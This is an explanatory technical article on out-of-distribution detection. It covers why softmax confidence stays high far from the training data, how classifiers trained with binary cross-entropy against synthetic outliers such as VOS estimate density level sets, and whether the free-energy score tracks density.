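# Binary cross-entropy between training data and synthetic outliers as a way to estimate a density level set

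## What problem is the loss meant to solve?

Out-of-distribution detection is the task of recognising inputs unlike the data a machine learning model was trained on. Inputs from the same source as the training data are called in-distribution (ID), and inputs from another source, such as a class absent from training, are called out-of-distribution (OOD). One family of methods trains a neural network to separate the training data from synthetic outliers using binary cross-entropy, the standard loss for two-class problems. Under suitable conditions, the trained network estimates a density level set, the region where the density of the training data exceeds a chosen level, and inputs outside that region are classified as OOD. *VOS* (Du, Wang and colleagues, 2022) proposed an influential version called Virtual Outlier Synthesis.

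Such a method is needed because of the assumption that test inputs come from the same distribution as the training inputs. Salehi, Mirzaei and colleagues (2021) call this the closed-set assumption in *A Unified Survey on Anomaly, Novelty, Open-Set, and Out-of-Distribution Detection*. Valdenegro-Toro (2026), in *Uncertainty in Machine Learning*, gives the example of a model trained only on cats and dogs, which can only answer "cat" or "dog" when shown a fox.

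A wrong answer matters more when the model is confident in it, and it often is. Du and colleagues open with two pictures of this. In the first, an object detector, a network that draws boxes around objects and labels them, is trained on driving images with ten classes such as car, rider and traffic sign. It gives a moose one of these labels with high confidence, although moose is not among the ten. The second is a toy problem in the plane. The data form three Gaussian (bell-shaped) clusters, one per class, and a three-way classifier trained on them stays highly confident in regions far from all three.

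### Why confidence stays high far from the data

A classifying network first turns its input into an embedding, a vector z that usually comes from the layer just before the class outputs. In the detector of Du and colleagues this is a list of 1,024 numbers for each candidate object. A last linear layer turns the embedding into logits, one raw score $f_k$ per class, and the softmax function turns the logits into probabilities:

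$$P(\text{class } k) = \frac{e^{f_k}}{e^{f_1} + \dots + e^{f_K}}$$

Softmax turns logits of 5, 2 and 0 into probabilities of about 0.947, 0.047 and 0.006. People usually call the largest of these the network's confidence.

Softmax probabilities must add up to one over the known classes, which leaves no probability for "none of these". They also stay the same if every logit falls by the same amount, so an input with much weaker evidence for every class can get the same probabilities. For example, logits of 5, 2, 0 and −5, −8, −10 give identical results.

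A one-dimensional version of the toy problem has two equally common classes, both Gaussian with variance 1, centred at −2 and +2. The exact probability of the right-hand class at a point x is $1/(1+e^{-4x})$. At x = 2, the centre of that class, this is 0.9997. At x = 10, it is even closer to 1, although the density of the data is lower by a factor of about 80 trillion. These probabilities are exact, so more data or better training would not change them. Softmax confidence measures which of the known classes fits best, assuming that one of them does. *Softmax is not Enough (for Adaptive Conformal Classification)* (2026) collects warnings on this point published between 2016 and 2024, including the view that the softmax reliably captures only aleatoric uncertainty, which comes from ambiguity in the data.

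Hein, Andriushchenko and Bitterwolf (2018), in *Why ReLU networks yield high-confidence predictions far away from the training data*, proved a version of this for real architectures built from ReLU units, which leave positive numbers unchanged and replace negative ones with zero. Such a network divides the input space into finitely many convex pieces, and on each piece every logit is a linear function of the input plus a constant. If almost any input x is multiplied by a growing factor α, the ray αx eventually enters a piece that it never leaves, because the pieces are convex and finite in number. There the logits have the form $\alpha\langle v_k, x\rangle + a_k$, so the gap between the top logit and the others grows linearly with α and the top probability tends to 1, provided the slopes $v_k$ of the classes differ, which is a very mild condition. For example, doubling the logits 5, 2, 0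 raises the confidence from 0.947 to 0.997. Dividing all logits by a fixed "temperature", a common way to soften a network's probabilities, does not change the limit.

Pixel values have an upper bound, so the theorem does not apply directly to images. Hein and colleagues therefore also measured confidence on images. Their network for CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes, had a mean confidence of 0.949 on CIFAR-10 test images. This fell only modestly on unfamiliar images, to 0.800 on photographs of house numbers and 0.825 on smoothed noise.

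Two standard metrics measure how useful such a drop is. AUROC is the probability that a random ID input scores above a random OOD input, so chance is 50%. FPR95 is the share of OOD inputs accepted when the threshold accepts 95% of ID inputs, so lower is better. With CIFAR-10 as ID and house numbers as OOD, AUROC was 85.0% and FPR95 was 78.3%. Papers in this field report both because a score can rank most pairs correctly and still accept nearly four in five house numbers at a realistic threshold.

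Extrapolation is probably only part of the problem. *Noise reduction in BERT NER models for clinical entity extraction* (2026) cites a 2021 analysis by Pearce and colleagues, who found that the more important cause of failure was overlap in the final layer, where the network maps unfamiliar inputs to nearly the same activations as familiar ones. The toy picture leaves this out because its "far" points really are far away. The overlap matters for any remedy that works on embeddings, because if a moose and a horse-drawn cart map to the same vector z, no function of z can tell them apart.

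### Recasting the problem as two classes

The softmax does not measure how common inputs like this one were in training. The natural measure is the density p, which is high where data are concentrated and low where they are sparse. A Gaussian with mean 0 and variance 1 has density 0.40 at 0 and 0.004 at 3. A density level set is the set of points where the density exceeds a level ρ. For the same Gaussian and ρ = 0.1, it is the interval from about −1.66 to 1.66. Estimating p everywhere is hard for vectors with hundreds of coordinates, but finding the edge of a level set requires only a yes or no at each point, which a two-class classifier provides.

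Such a classifier outputs a score g, with positive values meaning ID. Binary cross-entropy, also called the logistic loss, is $\log(1+e^{-g})$ for an ID point and $\log(1+e^{g})$ for an outlier. If an ID point scores g = 2 and an outlier scores g = −1, their losses are log(1 + e⁻²) = 0.127 and log(1 + e⁻¹) = 0.313, for an average of 0.220. Both scores are on the correct side of zero, but the outlier's loss is larger because its score is closer to zero. If the outlier had scored 1.5, on the wrong side, its loss would have been 1.70. The function $1/(1+e^{-g})$ converts the score into a probability of being ID, which is 0.88 for the ID point and 0.27 for the outlier with g = −1.

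Nobody can collect examples of everything a network has not seen, so the method generates points where the training data are sparse and treats them as outliers. It adds a branch with a single output, g, to the network and trains the branch with binary cross-entropy to separate data from outliers, while the rest of the network keeps learning its original task. At test time, g is the uncertainty score, and the method rejects inputs that score below a threshold. *Geometrically Constrained Outlier Synthesis* (2026) describes the VOS loss this way, with a target of 1 for ID samples and 0 for virtual outliers, the artificial points that VOS generates directly in embedding space. VOS computes g from the free energy, a single number that summarises the logits. In the three-cluster toy problem, training with virtual outliers shrinks the confident region to the area around the data.

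### From one-class methods to virtual outliers

Methods for drawing a boundary around data long predate VOS, and the early ones used no outliers. Support vector data description (SVDD) maps the data into a feature space with a kernel function, then finds the smallest sphere that encloses most of them. The one-class support vector machine finds the plane that separates the mapped data from the origin by the widest margin. With a Gaussian kernel the two methods are equivalent, and *A Unifying Review of Deep and Shallow Anomaly Detection* (2020) notes that their estimate converges to a density level set as the amount of data grows. Deep SVDD, from 2018, replaced the kernel with a neural network trained to map every training point close to a fixed centre. This objective has a trivial solution in which the network maps every possible input to the centre, whether or not it resembles the training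 data. Training on negative examples is one of several ways to prevent this.

Artificial negatives also predate 2022. *Generating Artificial Outliers in the Absence of Genuine Ones* (Steinbuss and Böhm, 2020) surveys a large literature on them. The most common use it lists is "casting" an unsupervised problem into a supervised one by training a classifier to tell genuine points from generated ones. The simplest method scatters outliers uniformly over the whole space. A classifier trained against uniform noise also converges, in theory, on a density level set, a link that *Bridging Unsupervised and Semi-Supervised Anomaly Detection* (2025) builds on. But the method works poorly in high dimensions, because nearly all the outliers end up far from the data, where they do little to determine where the boundary lies. Of points scattered uniformly in a square, 79% fall inside the largest circle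 that fits. The corresponding figure for a ball in ten dimensions is 0.25%, and in twenty it is about two in a hundred million.

Hendrycks, Mazeika and Dietterich (2018) used real images instead in *Deep Anomaly Detection with Outlier Exposure*. Outlier exposure adds a second term to the training loss, computed on a large auxiliary dataset that shares no examples with the test outliers. For a classifier, this term pushes the softmax towards equal probabilities on the auxiliary images. With photographs from the 80 Million Tiny Images collection as outliers, average AUROC for a CIFAR-10 classifier rose from 89.3% to 97.8%, and FPR95 fell from 34.9% to 9.5%. Hendrycks and colleagues count anomalies as the positive class, so FPR95 here is the share of ordinary images wrongly flagged when the threshold catches 95% of anomalies.

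Synthetic outliers did badly in the same experiments. When Hendrycks and colleagues used images distorted with noise, the classifier memorised the noise pattern and detected new anomalies no better than before. They also tried images from a generative adversarial network, in which a generator is trained against a second network trained to distinguish its images from real ones. With these images, FPR95 was 37.3%, compared with 32.3% for the plain classifier and 11.8% after outlier exposure.

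Ruff, Vandermeulen and colleagues (2020), in *Rethinking Assumptions in Deep Anomaly Detection*, then showed how little real data this can take. They treated one ImageNet class at a time as normal and trained a plain binary cross-entropy classifier against assorted other images. Its mean AUROC was 97.7%, compared with 85.7% for the best earlier method, and 64 outlier images were enough to beat the earlier methods. Performance dropped quickly once they blurred the outliers, so they attributed the classifier's success to the detail that natural images contain at several scales. That explanation does not apply to virtual outliers, which do not correspond to any image.

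Because real outliers work so well, the case for artificial ones has to rest on how hard real ones are to obtain. Somebody has to collect a varied set and then remove anything that belongs to the known classes, because a car among the outliers trains the network to reject cars. Hendrycks and colleagues removed every CIFAR image from their auxiliary set, and Du and colleagues, who ran outlier exposure as a comparison, also had to remove overlap from theirs. Object detection makes the job harder because a single photograph can contain both known and unknown objects. With text, Hendrycks and colleagues found that a network may learn superficial cues that give the outliers away unless preprocessing brings the outlier text closer to the training text. Even so, according to Peng, Yu and colleagues (2026) in *VMF-GOS*, leading methods for data in which some classes have few examples still typically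 rely on collections of real outliers such as 80 Million Tiny Images.

VOS generates outliers as embeddings instead of images, because embeddings have far fewer dimensions. It samples them from the low-density outer regions of a Gaussian fitted to each class. With everyday photographs as ID data and a second photo collection as the OOD test, Du and colleagues report an AUROC of 88.70%, against 83.67% for outliers from a generative adversarial network and 90.18% for outlier exposure with real images. On this evidence, VOS is more convenient than using real outliers but detects OOD inputs slightly less well. In later work, Peng and colleagues sample on a sphere instead of from Gaussians, and *Beyond Empirical Support* (2026) picks points in embedding space and then decodes them into full inputs. *Optimal Transport-Induced Samples against Out-of-Distribution Overconfidence* (2026) still addresses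 the same underlying problem, that classifiers are overconfident on unfamiliar inputs.

Valdenegro-Toro is sceptical of training a branch to separate ID data from a particular OOD dataset. He writes that the branch will probably do well on that dataset and fail on others, because unknown inputs vary endlessly, and he advises the approach only where the OOD data are known in advance. The results of Hendrycks and colleagues are evidence against the strong claim that such training never carries over to other datasets, since a house-number classifier exposed only to natural photographs as outliers became better at detecting emojis. But they also found that a classifier for the 100 classes of CIFAR-100 hardly improved when its outliers came from the ten classes of CIFAR-10, so the variety of the outliers matters a good deal. Using virtual outliers assumes that points placed close around the data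 can substitute for that variety. Whether they can depends on the boundary that a classifier trained with the two-class loss learns from them.

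## Why does separating data from outliers estimate a level set?

A classifier trained with binary cross-entropy learns how dense the training data are at each point relative to the outliers. Its boundary is a contour of that relative density, and the region inside the contour is a level set. A short calculation proves this and shows which level the classifier finds and which threshold gives a different one.

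### The score that minimises the loss

Let p be the density of the ID embeddings, q the density of the outliers, and s the weight of the ID term in the loss, so that the outlier term has weight 1 − s. With unlimited data, the loss is

$$\int \left[\, s\,p(z)\log(1+e^{-g(z)}) + (1-s)\,q(z)\log(1+e^{g(z)}) \,\right] dz$$

If the network is flexible enough to set the score at each point independently, it can minimise the bracket separately at every z. The first term falls as g rises and the second term grows, so the minimum lies where their slopes cancel:

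$$\frac{s\,p}{1+e^{g}} = \frac{(1-s)\,q\,e^{g}}{1+e^{g}}$$

Solving for g gives

$$g^*(z) = \log\frac{s\,p(z)}{(1-s)\,q(z)}$$

The bracket is convex in g, so there is no other minimum. For example, if p = 0.3 and q = 0.1 at some point and the weights are equal, the best score is log 3 = 1.10, which converts to a probability of 0.75. This matches the proportion of training points near that point that are data, which is three in four.

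The score is positive exactly where p/q exceeds (1 − s)/s. The boundary is therefore the level set of p/q at ρ = (1 − s)/s. Equal weights give ρ = 1, the region where data are denser than outliers, and s = 0.8 gives the larger region with ρ = 0.25. Moving the threshold after training has the same effect as changing the weight. Accepting points whose probability of being ID exceeds c selects the level

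$$\rho = \frac{c}{1-c}\cdot\frac{1-s}{s}$$

The rule g > t on the score selects $\rho = e^{t}(1-s)/s$. The weight used in training therefore matters little if the user sets the threshold after training, for instance at the value that accepts 95% of held-out ID data.

The number of outliers also acts as a weight. Summing the loss over n data points and m outliers without reweighting gives s = n/(n + m) and ρ = m/n. The same ratio of sample sizes appears in the optimum that Gutmann derives in *NCE and its Generalizations* for noise-contrastive estimation, a statistical technique built on this calculation. Gutmann and Hyvärinen (2012) use it to fit probability models in *Noise-Contrastive Estimation of Unnormalized Statistical Models, with Applications to Natural Image Statistics*. They choose noise with a known density q, so an estimate of p/q also gives p. The idea is older than their paper.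 *Calibrating simplified vine copulas with a noise contrastive estimation approach* (2026) credits an earlier textbook with the observation that logistic regression can estimate a density.

### An example in one dimension

Suppose p is the standard normal density, q is uniform between −5 and 5, and the weights are equal. Then q = 0.1 throughout the interval, and the best score is 1.38 − x²/2. The score is 1.38 at the centre (a probability of 0.80) and −3.12 at x = 3 (a probability of 0.04). It changes sign at x = ±1.66, where p is also 0.1. Because q is constant over the interval, a level set of p/q there is also a level set of p.

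The region between −1.66 and 1.66 holds 90.4% of the data. To hold 95%, it must extend to ±1.96, which requires ρ of about 0.58, equivalent to a probability threshold of about 0.37. If the outliers are drawn from a normal distribution with standard deviation 3 instead of a uniform one, the score becomes 1.10 − 4x²/9 and the boundary for ρ = 1 moves to ±1.57.

| Outliers | Level ρ | Probability threshold | Region | Data inside |
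|---|---|---|---|---|
| Uniform on [−5, 5] | 1 | 0.50 | −1.66 to 1.66 | 90.4% |
| Uniform on [−5, 5] | 0.58 | 0.37 | −1.96 to 1.96 | 95% |
| Normal, standard deviation 3 | 1 | 0.50 | −1.57 to 1.57 | 88.4% |
| Normal, standard deviation 3 | 0.54 | 0.35 | −1.96 to 1.96 | 95% |

At 95% coverage, the two kinds of outliers give the same region. In both cases p/q falls steadily with distance from zero, so the two scores rank all points between −5 and 5 in the same order, and only the threshold for 95% coverage differs.

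Even the perfect classifier makes many mistakes at its training task. With uniform outliers and ρ = 1, it rejects 9.6% of the data and accepts the 33.3% of outliers that fall inside the region, for an average error of 21.4%. This overlap is useful because training locates the boundary from the points on both sides of it.

In this example, p/q is never larger than 3.99. With four outliers per data point and no reweighting, ρ is 4, so the best classifier labels every point in the interval an outlier at the default threshold. It still ranks the points perfectly, and a lower threshold recovers the region.

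### From classification error to level-set error

Steinwart, Hush and Scovel (2005), in *A Classification Framework for Anomaly Detection*, proved the connection in general form. They call the distribution of the outliers the reference distribution, and they measure the density of the data relative to it, which is p/q in the notation used here. Their Proposition 2 gives the probability that a training point at z is data:

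$$\eta(z) = \frac{s\,p(z)}{s\,p(z) + (1-s)\,q(z)}$$

This is the optimal score converted into a probability. By Corollary 3, if s = 1/(1 + ρ), the set where η exceeds one half is the level set at ρ, except for a set of points that outliers hit with probability zero.

Both results describe a perfect classifier. Theorem 4 extends them to imperfect ones by showing that, for any sequence of classifiers, the level-set error tends to zero if and only if the excess risk does. The level-set error is the probability that a random outlier lands in exactly one of the estimated region and the true level set. The excess risk is the classifier's misclassification rate minus the lowest possible rate.

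The proof uses the fact that the excess risk equals the integral of |2η − 1| over the region of disagreement, weighted by how often training points fall there. The integrand is zero only where p/q equals ρ. Steinwart and colleagues assume that such points have probability zero, which rules out a density with a flat stretch at the chosen level. Under this assumption, the integral is zero only if the region of disagreement has probability zero.

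The theorem is useful because we can estimate a misclassification rate from held-out data and fresh outliers, but we can't compute the level-set error without knowing the true level set. According to Steinwart and colleagues, there was previously no rigorous way to compare anomaly detectors on unlabelled data.

However, the two errors can shrink at different rates. In the uniform example, putting the boundary at 1.96 instead of 1.66 misplaces 5.9% of the outliers but raises the misclassification rate only from 21.4% to 22.1%. Theorem 10 assumes that the probability of an outlier falling where p/q is within t of ρ is at most a constant times $t^{\kappa}$. The level-set error is then at most a constant times the excess risk to the power κ/(1 + κ). When the density crosses the level at a steady slope, as it does in the example, κ is 1 and the bound is proportional to the square root of the excess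 risk, so the excess risk must fall a hundredfold for the bound to fall tenfold.

Statisticians had long estimated level sets by maximising "excess mass", the share of data inside a region minus ρ times the share of outliers inside it. Adding a small patch to the region raises the excess mass exactly when p/q in the patch exceeds ρ, so the level set maximises it. Steinwart and colleagues showed that excess mass equals 1 − (1 + ρ) times the misclassification rate, a link they say had gone unnoticed. In the uniform example, the excess mass is 0.904 − 0.333 = 0.571, which equals 1 − 2 × 0.2145.

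They then built a support vector machine (SVM) based on the theorem. It uses the hinge loss, which is max(0, 1 − g) for a data point and max(0, 1 + g) for an outlier, with weights that match ρ. They proved that the SVM is consistent, meaning that the probability that the excess risk exceeds any fixed amount tends to zero as the sample grows, provided the data lie in a bounded region and the penalty on complicated boundaries weakens slowly enough. The key inequality is reversed in the journal article but correct in the conference version, *Density Level Detection is Classification*, by Steinwart, Hush and Scovel.

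The best score under the hinge loss is +1 inside the level set and −1 outside, so it contains no information about other levels, and a user who wants a different ρ has to train again. *Optimal rates for plug-in estimators of density level sets* describes the same drawback in methods that maximise excess mass, whereas an estimate of the whole density needs only a new threshold. Binary cross-entropy also needs only a new threshold, since its optimum gives p/q everywhere, but the estimation problem is harder. As *A Unifying Review of Deep and Shallow Anomaly Detection* points out, estimating a full density amounts to estimating every level set at once, and it generally takes more samples than any other way of estimating a single level set.

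Steinwart and colleagues compared their SVM with the one-class SVM and with methods that fit one or several Gaussians. In two simulated ten-dimensional problems, the data were close to Gaussian or to a mixture of two Gaussians, and the outliers were uniform. As expected, the Gaussian methods suited to each problem did best, and their SVM came next at most levels. The one-class SVM was clearly worse at low ρ, the range that matters in practice because high levels flag too much ordinary data. A third experiment used 16 months of network traffic from one computer, summarised each hour by 12 features. Their SVM and the Gaussian mixture performed almost equally on this data, with much lower error than the other two methods at nearly all levels.

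The comparison somewhat favours the new method, because that method minimises an approximation of the quantity used to score it. The one-class SVM does not use a reference distribution, and Steinwart and colleagues acknowledge that the choice of measure may penalise it. They tested on uniform points instead of real attacks, so the traffic experiment measures how well each method found the level set rather than how many intrusions it would catch.

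### The outliers help to define an anomaly

Steinwart and colleagues stress that the reference distribution q is part of the definition of an anomaly. The choice of q and ρ determines which points count as anomalous. Many older methods choose q implicitly. For example, fitting a mixture of Gaussians and thresholding its density amounts to choosing a uniform q.

Replacing uniform outliers with a wide Gaussian made little difference in the example, because both surround the data. Outliers on one side of the data work less well. If p is standard normal and q is normal with mean 3 and standard deviation 1, the best score is 4.5 − 3x. The centre of the data scores 4.5, and x = −10 scores 34.5. Any threshold that accepts the centre also accepts −10, which the data essentially never take. The theorem still holds, because outliers are even rarer at −10 than data are, but the level set of p/q is no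 longer a region where data are dense.

*Bridging Unsupervised and Semi-Supervised Anomaly Detection* gives a medical example in which a classifier learns to separate healthy patients from sick ones with high blood pressure, then labels a patient with unusually low blood pressure as healthy. The paper proposes mixing uniform outliers in with the known anomalies, so that q never comes close to zero. A small share of uniform outliers covering −10 would make p/q practically zero there.

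The formula breaks down where q is zero. In the first example, p/q is infinite beyond ±5, so the best score at x = 6 is infinitely high. Only about six in ten million data points fall beyond ±5, so a training set will usually contain neither data nor outliers there, and the network's score is an extrapolation. If outliers are confined to a narrow shell around the data, the same problem occurs beyond the shell. Theorem 4 does not limit the error in these regions, because it measures error only where outliers fall.

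Steinwart and colleagues justify the method for outliers drawn from the chosen reference distribution, with a classifier adjusted to match, and caution that other, heuristic ways of generating outliers may perform badly. Any generator has some distribution q, so a classifier trained against its outliers still tends towards a level set of p relative to q. But if q varies sharply from place to place, this set may be very different from a level set of p itself.

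Users often want to detect something specific, such as intrusions hidden in unlabelled traffic. Level-set estimation would give the best possible intrusion detector if the outliers came from the true distribution of intrusions and ρ were twice the share of intrusions in the traffic. In practice, the user has to guess both. Steinwart and colleagues point out that a method can therefore solve its level-set problem almost perfectly and still be a poor detector. For the same reason, they object to judging anomaly detectors by their error on labelled benchmarks, since that error depends on both the quality of the estimate and the quality of the guess.

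An experiment on images shows how much the guess can matter. Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2022), in *Out-of-Distribution Detection with Class Ratio Estimation*, start from earlier detectors that score an image by the ratio of two densities, each usually estimated by a generative model, a network that learns the distribution of images. They replace the generative models with one binary classifier. If the classifier sees equal numbers of data and outliers, Bayes' rule gives

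$$\frac{p(x)}{q(x)} = \frac{P(\text{ID}\mid x)}{1-P(\text{ID}\mid x)}$$

so a probability of 0.75 means a ratio of 3. This is the optimal score for equal weights, before taking the logarithm.

They tried two kinds of outliers with CIFAR-10 as ID data. The first were crops of the CIFAR-10 images themselves, enlarged to full size, which keep local texture but disturb the overall composition. The second were 300,000 varied photographs from 80 Million Tiny Images. The figures are AUROC in per cent:

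| OOD test images | Outliers: enlarged crops | Outliers: varied photographs |
|---|---|---|
| House numbers | 98.0 | 98.2 |
| CIFAR-100 | 54.7 | 85.9 |
| Scenes | 37.0 | 97.3 |
| Celebrity faces | 58.3 | 96.5 |

The two columns differ only in q. On scenes, the classifier trained against crops did worse than chance. But with CIFAR-100 as ID data and house numbers as OOD, crops did better than varied photographs, scoring 98.2% compared with 87.9%.

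Zhang and colleagues also took two precautions against q being zero. They added the ID training images to the outlier set, which guarantees some outliers wherever there are data. If these copies make up a share α of the outliers, p/q cannot exceed 1/α, but the ranking of images stays the same as without them. They also added Gaussian noise to the outliers so that they would cover the whole space, and to the ID images so that the classifier couldn't separate the two sets by noise level alone. AUROC was higher and much steadier during training with the noise than without it.

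### Detectors with the same optimum

AUROC and FPR95 depend only on how a score ranks inputs. In *Breaking Down Out-of-Distribution Detection*, Bitterwolf, Meinke and colleagues (2022) therefore treat two scores as equivalent if one is a strictly increasing function of the other. By this standard, p/q, its logarithm and the classifier's probability that an input is ID are all equivalent, whatever the weight s. The density p is equivalent to the output of a perfect classifier trained against uniform noise.

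They then worked out the ideal score of several detectors that train on outliers. In the table below, P is the probability that an input is ID rather than a training outlier, M is the largest class probability given that the input is ID, and K is the number of classes. The last column gives average FPR95 over seven OOD test sets, with CIFAR-10 as ID data and OpenImages, a large photo collection, as outliers.

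| Detector | Ideal score | Same ranking as p/q? | FPR95 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Binary classifier sharing a network with the class outputs | P | Yes | 19.6% |
| Energy trained to be low on data and high on outliers | Increasing linear function of P | Yes | 18.6% |
| Extra class for outliers, scored by one minus its probability | P | Yes | 18.8% |
| Extra class for outliers, scored by the largest known-class probability | P × M | No | 16.5% |
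| Outlier exposure | P × (M − 1/K) + 1/K | No | 15.2% |

The three detectors with the same ideal score had similar results, even though their training losses look different. All five detectors did far better than an ordinary classifier's confidence, which had an FPR95 of 53.0%. The gaps between these approaches nearly disappeared in the average over five dataset combinations, and Bitterwolf and colleagues concluded that none was consistently best.

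Including M can help or hurt. It helps when the test inputs resemble the ID data more than they resemble the training outliers. For example, the shared binary classifier had learned to tell CIFAR-10 from OpenImages. On CIFAR-100 images, its FPR95 was 77.5%, worse than the 60.4% of ordinary confidence, probably because many of these images fall on the CIFAR-10 side of its boundary. Multiplying its output by M lowered the FPR95 to 58.8%.

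Bitterwolf and colleagues imagine a case where M makes detection worse. A classifier identifies the issuing country of one-euro coins, but all countries share the design on one side. A photograph of that side is ID but doesn't show which country issued the coin, so M is 1/K. The ideal score of outlier exposure is then also 1/K, the same as for a poker chip that the detector has learned to treat as an outlier. The score P easily separates the coin from the chip.

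### What the theorem assumes

The derivation holds for a fixed embedding. In joint training, the network keeps changing the embeddings, so p changes at each step, and so does q if the outliers depend on the current embeddings. The derivation then gives the best score for each embedding but doesn't determine which embedding the network learns. Training can also reduce the loss by moving the data away from the outliers instead of estimating the two densities better.

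One advantage of the ratio p/q over the density p alone is that it does not depend on the scale of the embedding, provided the outliers stretch with the data. Stretching the embedding by a factor of two in one direction halves p, but it also halves q, so p/q stays the same.

The classifier also has to be flexible enough to represent the best score, which is a parabola in the uniform example. A straight-line score, a + bx, cannot match it. Because the data and outliers are both symmetric about zero, the best line is g = 0, which gives every point a probability of one half and identifies no region, however much training data there is.

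The third requirement is enough data, which is much harder to meet in high dimensions. Suppose the data and the outliers have 1,024 dimensions, the size of the embedding in Du and colleagues' object detector, and every coordinate is independent and normal with mean 0. The standard deviation is 1 for the data and 3 for the outliers. Nearly all the data then lie about 32 units from the centre, and nearly all the outliers about 96. The level set for ρ = 1 has its boundary at 50.3, but a classifier with its boundary at 40 or 80 would also make practically no errors on any realistic sample, so the training points do not determine where in the gap the boundary belongs.

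*Telescoping Density-Ratio Estimation* (2020) calls such a gap a density chasm. In its experiments, estimating p/q with a classifier typically worked well when the Kullback–Leibler divergence (the average of log(p/q) over the data) was below about 20. In the Gaussian example, the divergence is 0.65 per coordinate, so it passes 20 at 31 coordinates. Beyond that point, adding data improves the estimate very slowly. In one test, the error fell only linearly as the sample size grew exponentially.

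*Featurized Density Ratio Estimation* (2021) illustrates the failure with two one-dimensional Gaussians with variance 1 and means m and −m. The best score is 2mx, which logistic regression can represent exactly. But if every sample from one Gaussian lies to the right of every sample from the other, a steeper line always has a lower loss, so the fitted slope grows without limit. The point where the score changes sign may still be roughly right, but thresholds on the score no longer correspond to other levels, which removes the main convenience of the logistic loss.

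A large difference between p and q also makes optimisation harder. *Statistical applications of contrastive learning* (2022) finds that, for a standard normal and a wider Gaussian in ten dimensions, the logistic loss becomes flat as the two move apart. One remedy is to insert intermediate distributions between p and q so that neighbouring distributions overlap. *Telescoping Density-Ratio Estimation* does this with a chain of binary classifiers, and *Estimating the Density Ratio between Distributions with High Discrepancy* (2023) uses a single multi-class classifier.

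Uniform noise in image space is an extreme case because, as Ruff and colleagues note, filling the space would take massive amounts of it. When Bitterwolf and colleagues trained a classifier to separate CIFAR-10 from such noise, the loss fell almost to zero within a few epochs. The classifier had an AUROC of 100% on uniform noise but averaged 45.9%, below chance, on seven other test sets. Two generative models that estimate p directly should ideally give the same ranking as the classifier, but methods that share an optimum can rank images differently when training ends far from it. On house numbers, the classifier had an AUROC of 71.2%, and the generative models had 21.0% and 7.1%.

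Zhou, Lau and colleagues (2024) quantify the requirement in *Learning to Detect Cyber Attacks*, where they extend the theorem of Steinwart and colleagues to ReLU networks, again with the hinge loss. Their bound on the level-set error depends on the smaller of the two sample sizes, so they recommend at least as many outliers as data points. If the density has a bounded rate of change (is Lipschitz) and crosses the level at a steady slope, the bound shrinks as n^(−1/(d + 3)), ignoring logarithmic factors, where n is the smaller sample size and d is the number of dimensions. Halving the bound then takes 16 times as much data in one dimension and 8,192 times as much in ten. Smoother densities allow faster rates.

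The bound covers the worst case, and real data may be much easier. Zhou and colleagues trained on up to 53,875 records of normal network traffic with 119 features, plus an equal number of uniform outliers, and found that accuracy levelled off as the sample grew. Convergence would produce such a plateau, but a plateau alone doesn't show that the network has found the true level set. Sampling outliers close to the data, as VOS does, narrows the gap that makes the boundary hard to locate, but it leaves most of the embedding space without outliers.

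## How is the loss attached to a classifier, and is its energy a density?

A classifier outputs K logits, whereas the logistic loss needs a single score g. VOS computes that score from the free energy of the logits:

$$E = -\log\left(e^{f_1} + \dots + e^{f_K}\right)$$

For logits of 5, 1 and 0, the exponentials sum to 152.1, so E = −5.02. The largest logit dominates the sum, and −E always lies between the largest logit and that logit plus log K. Low energy therefore means that at least one class has a high logit, which people read as a sign that the input is in-distribution.

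### Energy as a score

In *Energy-based Out-of-distribution Detection*, Liu, Owens and colleagues (2020) proposed using the energy instead of softmax confidence in any trained classifier. The logarithm of the confidence equals E plus the largest logit. In the example, −5.02 + 5 = −0.02, which is the logarithm of 0.976. The energy therefore depends on how high the largest logit is, while confidence depends only on the gaps between logits. In Liu and colleagues' illustration, a network trained on CIFAR-10 gave a CIFAR-10 photograph and a picture of a house number confidences of 1.0 and 0.99, but energies of −11.19 and −7.11.

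Switching that network's score from confidence to energy lowered the average FPR95 across six OOD test sets from 51.04% to 33.01%, a large gain in 2020 for a change that required no training. AUROC rose only from 90.90% to 91.88% on average, and it fell on textures and house numbers, so most of the benefit came at the threshold that accepts 95% of ID inputs. With CIFAR-100 as ID data, FPR95 improved less, from 80.41% to 73.60%.

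### Does the energy track the density?

Liu and colleagues argue that energy works because it measures density. They treat the classifier as an energy-based model, in which

$$p(x) = \frac{e^{-E(x)}}{Z}$$

where Z is the constant that makes the density integrate to one. Then log p(x) = −E(x) − log Z, so ranking inputs by energy ranks them by density, and nobody has to compute Z. The construction comes from *Your Classifier is Secretly an Energy Based Model* (2019), which interprets $e^{f_k}/Z$ as the joint density of the input and class k, and then sums over the classes.

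Du and colleagues give a shorter argument that the logarithm of the sum of the exponentials is proportional to log p(x), up to an unknown factor. They note that the class probability equals both p(x, k)/p(x) and $e^{f_k}$ divided by that sum. This does not follow, because two equal fractions can have different denominators, as 3/4 and 6/8 do. The ratio between the sum and p(x) can vary from one input to the next, so the equality does not limit how far energy departs from density.

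Adding the same constant to every logit changes the energy but not the softmax probabilities. Logits of (5, 1, 0) and (2, −2, −3) both give probabilities of 0.976, 0.018 and 0.007, but their energies are −5.02 and −2.02. If the density formula held, an input with the first logits would be about 20 times as likely as an input with the second. The classification loss depends only on the probabilities, so for a given label it is the same for both.

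*Your Classifier is Secretly an Energy Based Model* acknowledges this and calls the shift an extra degree of freedom. Its method uses that freedom to fit p(x) along with the class probabilities. An ordinary classifier's training loss has no term for p(x).

In the one-dimensional example with Gaussian classes centred at −2 and +2, logits of −2x and 2x give exactly the right class probabilities, but their energy does not track the density. The energy is −4 at x = 2, the centre of a class, and −20 at x = 10, where the data are about 80 trillion times less dense. Judged by energy, the far point is therefore much more familiar. Adding −x²/2 to both logits leaves the probabilities unchanged but makes the energies −2 and 30. The difference of 32 is the logarithm of the density ratio, so the energy now tracks the density.

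In a real network, something has to determine the shift, and the classification loss has little influence on it. The gradients of that loss with respect to the K logits add up to zero. Under plain gradient descent, the average of the last layer's class weight vectors therefore keeps its random starting value, except that weight decay, a common penalty on large weights, shrinks it towards zero. If the average reaches zero, and the average bias does too, the logits of every input average zero and the energy becomes

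$$E = \frac{1}{K}\sum_{k=1}^{K}\log P(\text{class } k)$$

In this case, energy is a function of the softmax probabilities alone. Both sets of logits in the example would become (3, −1, −2), with an energy of −3.02. This may explain much of energy's advantage over confidence without reference to density, because confidence can't rise above 1, but the log-probabilities of the unlikely classes keep changing even when confidence is near 1.

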